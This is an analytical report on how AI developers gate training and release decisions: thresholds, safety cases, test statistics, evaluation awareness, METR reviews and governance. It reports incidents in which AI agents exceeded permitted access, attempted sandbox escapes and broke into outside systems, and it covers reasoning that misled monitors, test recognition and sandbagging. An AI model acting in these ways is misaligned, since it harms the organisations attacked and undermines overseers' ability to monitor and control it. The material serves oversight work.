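| Anthropic, internal review | A model is about to enter internal use | Presumably, internal use |
| Anthropic, risk reports | The end of a reporting period | Nothing automatically |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Deployment and development |
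| Amazon | Evaluations show that a model crossed a threshold | Deployment |

Developers can also move their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both changed since the previous report. Such changes can be justified, because a threshold written two years ago may describe the danger badly. But developers will be most easily persuaded that a threshold is flawed when a valuable model is about to cross it. One safeguard is to publish results against both the old and new thresholds. Another is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers that sign it to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached, so they always have the next threshold in writing before they need it.

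### Safety cases for training runs

A review gate partway through a training run has to rest on an argument about the rest of the run. Companies in aviation and nuclear power do this with a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use or stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It regards full safety cases as a long-term aim because each new level of AI ability brings complications that aircraft do not.

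The Indian Express summarises the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case for an RL run along these lines would make three connected claims:

- The training does not reward cheating, because staff and AI agents have cleaned the data and the graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- A model that misbehaves anyway can't get out, because testers attacked the training environment using versions of the model saved during the run.
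- If it does start to get out, a live monitor will alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

OpenAI also recommends blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises most tests, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and the first claim loses much of its support. A reviewer can work through a structure like this quickly because it shows which evidence supports each claim. However, the guidelines stop at RL, so they would not have covered internal use of a finished model.

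Anthropic's August report has a similar structure. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment nobody knows about is very unlikely. If the latter is wrong, the argument depends more on a weaker claim, that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, such as abilities that change suddenly as models grow. Readers can therefore see where the argument is weakest, which a simple pass mark wouldn't show them.

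Safety cases suit an organisation that is short of reviewers, because the project team assembles the argument. If a reviewer would need 80 hours to reconstruct the facts but only 25 to challenge a written case, one reviewer can cover three projects instead of one. The weakness is that the team writes to persuade. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

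One partial remedy is to make the team write down what would prove it wrong. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. A reviewer can use such conditions as triggers for reopening a review. If the safety case for an RL run assumes that the model can't reach the internet, a single successful connection should reopen the review, even if everything else is going well.

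### Two thresholds instead of one

With a single pass mark, two systems with nearly the same score can get opposite decisions. In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose two thresholds for each measure. The *outer threshold* is the minimum, below which the organisation won't use the system at all. The *inner threshold* is the level at which it can use the system widely without extra controls. A system that scores between the two gets a conditional go, with closer review or narrower use and a date for reaching the inner threshold. The business owner, the model's owner and the risk staff agree on both thresholds before they see any results.

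Suppose a bank sets an outer threshold of 90% and an inner one of 97% for the share of billing queries an assistant must answer correctly. A test on a sample of queries gives only a range for the true figure, and the rule uses the pessimistic end of that range:

| Test result | Likely range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 396 of 400 correct | 98% to 100% | Go |
| 190 of 200 correct | 92% to 98% | Conditional go |
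| 93 of 100 correct | 88% to 98% | More tests |
| 160 of 200 correct | 74% to 86% | No-go |

(The ranges come from the simplest formula for a 95% interval, which is rough for results this close to 100%.)

In the second row, the pessimistic figure of 92% is above the minimum but below 97%, so the assistant can start work under extra checks. In the third row, the sample is too small to tell whether the assistant is below the minimum or above the target. The algorithm in *EnterpriseVal* records this as a rejection with a warning that the sample was too small. The assistant still has to wait, but because of the warning, the team knows to test more instead of rebuilding. If the assistant kept scoring 93%, about 280 queries would narrow the range to 90% to 96%, enough for a conditional go. An assistant that is right 98% of the time would need about 750 queries to earn a full go. The team should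 fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps retesting until the assistant passes, the assistant will eventually pass by chance.

A conditional go takes more reviewer time than any other outcome because it commits reviewers to extra checks. Suppose a team grants four a month, each needs 10 extra review hours a month, and the average system takes six months to reach the inner threshold. By Little's law, an average of 24 systems will be under extra checks at any time, using 240 of the 300 review hours a month in the earlier example. If each permission expires after three months and the system then stops, the extra checks will use at most 120 hours a month. If an organisation doesn't enforce these expiry dates, systems that never met its standard will gradually take up its review capacity.

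Ali and colleagues tried the thresholds at a global bank, where two AI models drafted sections of credit memos. The bank had set an outer threshold of 75% and an inner one of 80% for the share of mandatory policy items the system caught. Llama 4 scored 95%. Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80%, which under the rule earned it only a conditional go, because a full go required more than 80%. The pilot had not recorded sample sizes, so nobody could tell whether the difference between 80% and 81% meant anything. For the same reason, the pilot illustrates the method but does not test it.

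Writing the thresholds down still exposed mistakes. For one measure, the supposedly stricter threshold was looser, and in another project the original design had the model grade its own work.

### Why good scores shouldn't offset a bad one

In this method, a system gets a full go only if it passes on every measure. Ali and colleagues do rank systems by an average, which gives credit for excellent results. They convert each result to a common scale on which 0 is the outer threshold and 1 is the inner threshold, with scores limited to between −1 and 3. With six measures weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 averaged 2.45 and Llama 4 averaged 2.59.

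A system could get the top mark on five measures and the bottom mark on the sixth, the share of sentences that its sources don't support. It would average (5 × 3 − 1)/6, or 2.33, only a little behind Gemini. The bank's thresholds for that share were 10% and 5%, so the bottom mark means at least 15%. A bank that decided by the average could therefore end up relying on memos in which one sentence in seven, or one in two, is unsupported, and excellent citations elsewhere wouldn't help an analyst who acted on an invented figure.

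The same applies to a frontier model. If testers can break out of an RL run's environment, passing the alignment tests doesn't make that environment secure. One safeguard can replace another only if both would stop the same harm, and even then a weakness in one leaves the other without a backup.

When a system must pass every measure, each added measure makes a good system more likely to be rejected. If a good system has an independent 95% chance of passing each measure, it has a 74% chance of passing all six and a 36% chance of passing all twenty. Ali and colleagues therefore advise gating only on measures tied to a serious harm. The rest can go into the ranking.

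They are less strict about how much evidence a system needs. They score its autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of its errors from 1 to 4, then average the two and round up. A level 4 system needs hostile testing and independent validation. An assistant that only answers questions scores 0 for autonomy, so even with the worst consequences it reaches only level 2, which requires neither. Averaging lets low autonomy offset severe harm, the same fault as in averaged scores for risk tiers. Using the higher of the two scores when the consequences are severe would avoid this.

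### Reviews tied to releases and reviews on a calendar

The gates described so far depend on an event in a particular project, but a company can also review all its AI work at fixed intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company's whole use of AI rather than one model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than timed to public releases.

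METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly could have started small *rogue deployments*, meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. A review tied to releases might never have covered this risk, because the risk depends on how staff use the models and how well the company monitors them.

Reviews on a calendar can use far fewer hours. METR gives no figures, so suppose that a full review takes 80 hours, of which 50 go on things every model shares, such as monitoring and security, and 30 on the model itself. A company could review each release in full, hold one full review a quarter that covers only its most capable model, or review the shared part once a quarter and spend 30 hours on each release:

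| Releases in the quarter | Full review of each release | One quarterly review | Shared part once, plus each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 240 | 80 | 140 |
| 6 | 480 | 80 | 230 |

Reviewing on a quarterly calendar takes fewer hours than reviewing each release when there is more than one release a quarter. A hospital that buys one system a year is better off reviewing it on arrival and again when the supplier changes the model. The option in the top row is risky for a developer, because staff may be using a powerful unreleased model every day during a quarter with no releases.

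Reviewing at intervals saves oversight capacity but delays the discovery of problems. If problems are equally likely to start at any time, a quarterly review begins on average about six weeks after a problem does. METR left a longer interval between assessments. It expected agents' ability to keep a rogue deployment going to grow substantially within months, and tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between METR's previous assessment and the planned one.

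A calendar review also can't stop anything by itself. METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently and redact private information, and METR had no authority to hold back a model. Inside a company, managers can give a calendar review the power to stop work by agreeing beforehand which findings will close which gates. For instance, if the quarterly review finds that monitors miss too many planted attacks, no RL run passes its next gate until someone fixes the monitors.

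Combining the two methods takes 230 hours in the six-release quarter, less than half of what six full reviews would take, and every release is still checked before it goes out. The shared part would also have to cover internal models, which have no release to trigger a check. OpenAI is also trying reviews tied to the size of the work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on the company's largest RL run. Outside assessors are scarce too, and the largest run is a reasonable guess at where a new ability will first appear, though it could appear sooner in a smaller run with better tools.

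## Judging the evidence at a gate

A reviewer at a gate can mistakenly pass an unsafe project or block a safe one. A stricter standard makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Only better evidence reduces both, and gathering it takes review hours.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose 4 of 20 projects are unsafe and reviewers catch 80% of unsafe projects. If their misses are independent, they catch all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one unsafe project passes is 59%. That chance rises to 87% if they rush and catch only 60%, and it is still 19% if they catch 95%.

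Say the reviewers also wrongly block a tenth of the safe projects, rushed or not:

| | Full reviews | Rushed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe projects passed, on average | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Safe projects passed, on average | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Chance that a passed project is unsafe | 5.3% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one unsafe project passes | 59% | 87% |

Whether 5.3% is low enough depends on the losses. If passing an unsafe project loses $50 million on average and blocking a safe one loses $1 million, blocking is better whenever 50*p* is more than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the project is unsafe. The cut-off is 1 in 51, or about 2%, and *p* is still above that for projects that pass either kind of review.

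When reviewers are scarce, the cost of a false alarm also includes the time they spend clearing it. If that takes 30 hours, and an hour is worth the $75,000 implied by the earlier example of choosing among five projects, blocking a safe project costs $3.25 million instead of $1 million. The cut-off rises to about 6%. A project that has passed a full review can now proceed, but one that has passed a rushed review cannot.

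Busy reviewers have a sound reason to block fewer doubtful projects, but only if they don't also rush their reviews. This reason no longer applies when the possible harm is very large. If an unsafe project could cost $10 billion, accounting for the reviewers' time raises the cut-off for blocking it only from a 0.01% chance that it is unsafe to a 0.03% chance, and no ordinary review could show that a project was below either figure.

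### A cheap test before a deep one

If the rushed review takes 15 hours and the full one takes 30, a team with 300 hours could do a rushed review of all 20 projects, but it would need 600 hours to review them all fully.

It could instead run a three-hour test on every project and fully review only those the test flags. If the test flags 95% of unsafe projects and a quarter of safe ones, it uses 60 hours and flags 7.8 projects on average. Full reviews of those take another 234 hours, bringing the total to 294. The two stages together catch 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, of unsafe projects, and the chance that at least one gets through is 67%. That is much lower than 87%, and not far above the 59% that would take twice the hours.

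The quick test has to err on the side of flagging projects. If it flagged only 70% of unsafe projects, the two stages together would catch 56% of them, which is worse than rushing every review.

Developers describe similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests, which can keep up with frequent model updates, with "deep dives" by experts. The experts also check that the automated tests measure the right things, so they can't look only at what those tests flag. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's rule requiring in-depth testing whenever preliminary tests can't rule out a hazardous ability.

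Later stages of a review cannot find cases in material that the first stage never examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

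### What 300 clean tests prove

If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The organisation in the earlier example, which ran 10,000 agent sessions a day, could therefore see as many as 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30,000 clean tests.

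One failure in 300 tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. If the team then fixes the fault and reruns only the failed test, the bound doesn't return to 1%, because the other 299 results came from the system before the fix.

The formula also assumes that each test provides new evidence. Anthropic used 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times, to measure one kind of bad reasoning. If a pass/fail test with this design produced 60 clean runs, the bound would be about 5%. But if the system nearly always behaved the same way within a scenario, the 60 runs would amount to only 12 tests, and up to 22% of such scenarios could produce a failure. Repeated runs are still useful because a single run can't reveal that an agent fails intermittently. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that such an agent may be unacceptable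 even if its average score looks strong.

Rare failures are hard to find by chance. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. At that rate, 300 runs would have a 1.3% chance of including at least one such run.

The risk varies greatly between situations, though, and this average doesn't show that. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Three such runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem, which 300 ordinary tests would probably have missed.

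### Tests that miss the danger

Anthropic audits its models before release, but those audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In the incidents, the models had instructions that ruled out internet access, while a configuration error had left it open. The company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its stated scope. It has since added such tests, which put its models in a different order depending on the scenario:

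| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to break out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A gate that used only the sandbox test would have passed Mythos 5.1, although the model caused severe harm in a third of the security exercises. The percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear permissions.

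A third test copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of Anthropic's production models attacked. From that result alone, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the models were safe or the test was too weak. But Anthropic also tested a model it had deliberately trained to cheat at tasks, and that model attacked in 38% of runs. The test could therefore detect at least one kind of bad model, which makes the clean results stronger evidence that the production models are safe.

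Even a well-chosen test can be too noisy to support a decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with training environments that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between past runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra environments made the model lazy, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing those environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

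The evidence about usability was clear and the evidence about safety was not, so the decision rested on usability. A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally safe. If the true rates of misbehavior are 10% for one version and 15% for the other, testers who run each 150 times will find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. They would need nearly 700 runs of each to find it 80% of the time. More tests can't remove the variation between training runs, so when the results are unclear, the team that wants to drop a safety measure should have to justify dropping it.

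A model's explanations can mislead reviewers too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim and said it should not have relied on Claude's stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had shown *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that let it continue the task. When researchers edited the record to make the environment look more real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

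The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when the researchers removed the reasoning. A low flag rate is therefore weak evidence at a gate unless somebody has tested the monitor against a model that produces persuasive reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the newest model did best.

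A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. Anthropic has measured something closer to unprompted awareness, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published little about how those choices changed, which is what a reviewer would most need to know.

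A model may behave better in a test because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only when they had stated that the environment was fake. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests overstated the danger but still helped to compare models, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

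The effect may also be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested made little difference to their behaviour. However, models can recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore warns that the rate at which models say they are being tested may be unreliable. A pass mark based on that rate would favour models that recognise a test but don't mention it.

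A cautious reviewer can ignore every test that the model recognised. If it recognised a share *r* of *n* clean tests, the bound becomes

3 / [n(1 − r)]

With 300 clean tests and a recognition rate *r* of 43%, about 171 tests count and the bound is 1.8%. If *r* is 80%, only 60 tests count and the bound rises to 5%. Both figures assume that the reviewer knows *r* and that unrecognised tests resemble real use. The second assumption may be wrong, since some tests may have gone unrecognised only because they were too easy to matter.

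If a model can recognise nearly every test, there may not be enough evidence to judge it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In March 2026, METR (2026) named test recognition as a possible weakness in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and this was its main disagreement with the company. If a gate stays closed by default, declining to judge has the same effect as a no-go until someone designs a better test.

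### Abilities nobody drew out and versions nobody tested

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has shown testers that it has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, has observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up.

Li and colleagues found that the questions that best revealed one model's awareness could do little better than chance on another. Asking every model the same questions understated a model's awareness by up to 0.08, while their weakest and strongest models differed by only 0.13.

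The effort needed in testing depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the developer it quoted half marks on this point, because the developer's policy listed methods such as fine-tuning and tool use without relating them to the effort attackers would make. A model might also underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*). OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

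Evidence can also come from a different version of the model than the one released. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model that became Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The test would therefore, if anything, overestimate the released version's ability at AI research, but it left open whether that version was better behaved.

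A model's behaviour can change a lot within one training run. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, improved from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 by the end. A reviewer who relied on the early result would have been too harsh, and another model could easily get worse instead. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it could sometimes improve models without major new training runs, so a new version may arrive without a large project to prompt a review.

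### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's review in May 2026 shows how a conclusion can be right when the evidence for it is inadequate. In February, Anthropic had reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of the relevant abilities were *saturated*, meaning models scored too near the top for the results to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

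METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero had to give the same answer.
- Its title and introduction told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".
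- Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the others. One of them never directly answered the question, but the company counted that person as a no.

Even with better wording, the sample would have been too small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same clear answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

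METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of outside evidence, including METR's own tests and the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. It judged that the report itself did not adequately support the conclusion, and would probably have disagreed on the report alone. The outside evidence is reassuring about the model, but reviewers at a gate before release don't have months of public use to draw on.

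For each claim, METR rated separately whether Anthropic had presented the information clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. Gate reviewers could do the same. If they record only that they agreed, nobody can tell later whether the project passed because of its evidence or because the reviewers already thought it was safe.

METR had very different levels of access for its later reviews. For the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. For the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it had extensive internal data. METR agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible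 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up, which would have been hard to discover from the public report alone.

### How long testing takes

Reviews this thorough take many weeks. The first took METR more than seven, from 6 March until it sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. For the November review, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks. Its verdict on the mid-July models came 16 weeks after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had released several newer models.

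Pressure to shorten testing isn't new. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for dangerous abilities, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

Automation helps evaluators run more tests. Running ten times as many in the same week cuts the 3/n bound to a tenth, if the tests are independent. Automation does less to help people think of a scenario they have never tested, or work out how to get the best performance from a new model, which is where the audits of Mythos 5 fell short.

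Some tests also can't run much faster. The models in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, so a three-day test window leaves time for only two of the longest runs back to back. A team can do hundreds of runs at once, but if it has to fix a fault and test again, the window will have closed.

### A checklist for a reviewer with four hours

A reviewer with half a day can't repeat the tests, but can check whether they support the decision:

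1. **Version (15 minutes).** Check that the testers used the version that will go ahead, with the same tools and safeguards. If not, ask what changed.
2. **Missing tests (45 minutes).** Write down the worst plausible harm before reading the results, then look for a test that would have revealed it. Check for impossible tasks, unclear permissions and runs as long as real use.
3. **Numbers (15 minutes).** Count the independent scenarios, work out 3/n and multiply by the expected number of uses.
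4. **Recognition (20 minutes).** Find out how often the model recognised the tests and how anyone knows. Recalculate the bound without those tests.
5. **Effort (30 minutes).** Ask who tried to draw out dangerous abilities, with what tools and for how long. Ask whether a model known to be bad failed the same test.
6. **Transcripts (75 minutes).** Read five, at least three of them chosen at random. Look at what the model did before reading its explanation.
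7. **Scoring (20 minutes).** Check that human experts agreed with any automated grader, and that the score measures the harm itself.
8. **Decision (20 minutes).** Record separately whether the evidence supports the claim and whether you agree with it. Name the finding that would reopen the review.

The seventh item draws on advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. Ryan explains in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model refusing every question about self-harm would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who needed help. Anthropic also recommends testing long conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

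A hospital reviewing a supplier's system will struggle with the fourth and fifth items because much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. It can ask the supplier for the answers and use the time saved to try the system on the hospital's own difficult cases. A reviewer with only one hour should do the first two items, since a clean result is worth very little if it comes from the wrong version or the wrong test.

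## Who decides, and who can overrule a project team

A reviewer who finds that the tests don't support a launch still needs someone with the authority to stop it. At most AI developers, that person is a senior executive who is usually also responsible for releasing the model on time.

### Who decides at the main developers

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, reverse the decision and order a different one.

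The advisory group has little independence from the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. Leadership also controls the budget for safeguards. The chief executive therefore answers for both the launch and the risk, and nothing in the framework requires a designated decider to be independent of the product. One person who sees both sides can weigh them properly, but may favor the launch because its date is close and definite, while an accident may never happen.

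Only the board committee can overrule the chief executive, but a launch can go ahead before the committee meets. Reversing a decision does little good once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights, so the committee needs to hear about irreversible decisions before anyone acts on them. The committee also needs expertise. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI alignment, joined it in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

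These arrangements may be changing. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes this. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas the 2025 framework had the group review every deployment within its scope. This may be loose wording, but project teams need to know whether the review is optional.

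Other developers' published rules are mostly thinner. This table shows who held each role under the 2025 policies, drawing for the other four companies on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*:

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
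| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | Staff who report on abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named; the board and a separate trust receive the reports |
| Amazon | The team that runs the tests | Senior leaders | Nobody named |
| Meta | Staff from several disciplines | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Not specified |

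A board can generally overrule its executives even if the safety policy doesn't mention the board, but a board with no defined role will probably hear about problems late.

At Amazon, the testing team reports any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The vice-president is presumably responsible for the launch date, but the other two are not. Anthropic's 2025 policy paired the chief executive with an officer whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. It did not make clear whether that officer shared in those decisions or only advised on them.

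### How a study graded the developers

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, carried out the December 2025 study behind this table. Its researchers graded the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and marked down phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored governance first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

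The governance score covered decision-making, challenge to management, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, followed by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Amazon scored 21%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median was 20%. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the low marks were for things another developer had already promised to do.

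Anthropic and OpenAI had different gaps:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% |
| Standing advisory committee | 10% | 90% |
| Ability to challenge management | 25% | 50% |
| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone who could challenge management.

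The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. The researchers also checked whether a process existed without judging its quality. OpenAI got 90% for an advisory committee that its leadership appoints and can bypass, and lost marks for the bypass only under a different criterion. Companies with weaker models can make ambitious promises more easily, because they are less likely to have to keep them. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's policy. The study is therefore a good guide to what is missing from the documents, but not to which company is safest.

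### Ways to give someone the power to refuse

Four arrangements make a refusal more likely to hold.

**A separate risk function.** Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. An AI developer could make its head of risk similarly independent by having the board appoint, pay and dismiss them. A risk officer whose bonus depends on the launch has the same incentive to approve it as the project team.

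Under **two-person approval**, a project proceeds only if two people approve it. In the earlier example, a full 30-hour review catches 80% of unsafe projects and a rushed 15-hour one catches 60%. If two people each do a rushed review and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%, in the same 30 hours. But they also wrongly block 19% of safe projects instead of 10%. Their misses won't be independent if both rely on a test report that leaves out the dangerous scenario. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only half of unsafe projects, the pair catches 75% even if their misses are independent, less than the 80% that one careful reviewer catches.

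Under a **default of no**, a project waits when the people who must approve it disagree. Before a rocket launch, for example, each station is asked in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, the chief executive can go ahead over the advisory group's objection. The drawback of this default of no is that added vetoes, like added measures at a gate, block more good work. It is better to give vetoes to a few people, each for a specific danger such as a security breach.

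**Protected dissent.** Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each major decision be challenged beforehand by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. A written record would show who made the decision and whether they accepted the challenge. It would name anyone who overrode a warning, but the challenger's name would stay private. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly.

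### Testing "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations lose control of AI by delegating until nobody is able to refuse. They propose three measures: a named person for every consequential decision, an independent supervisor who can stop certain actions, and published figures for how long each new model took to build and to check. A developer's account of its controls should identify a person, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested.

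OpenAI's 2025 framework meets about half of this standard. It is dated, and the company has since used its power to stop, by pausing training and holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. But the framework identifies the decision-maker by job title, not by name, and does not state how many decisions changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that number more informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervisors or careless project teams.

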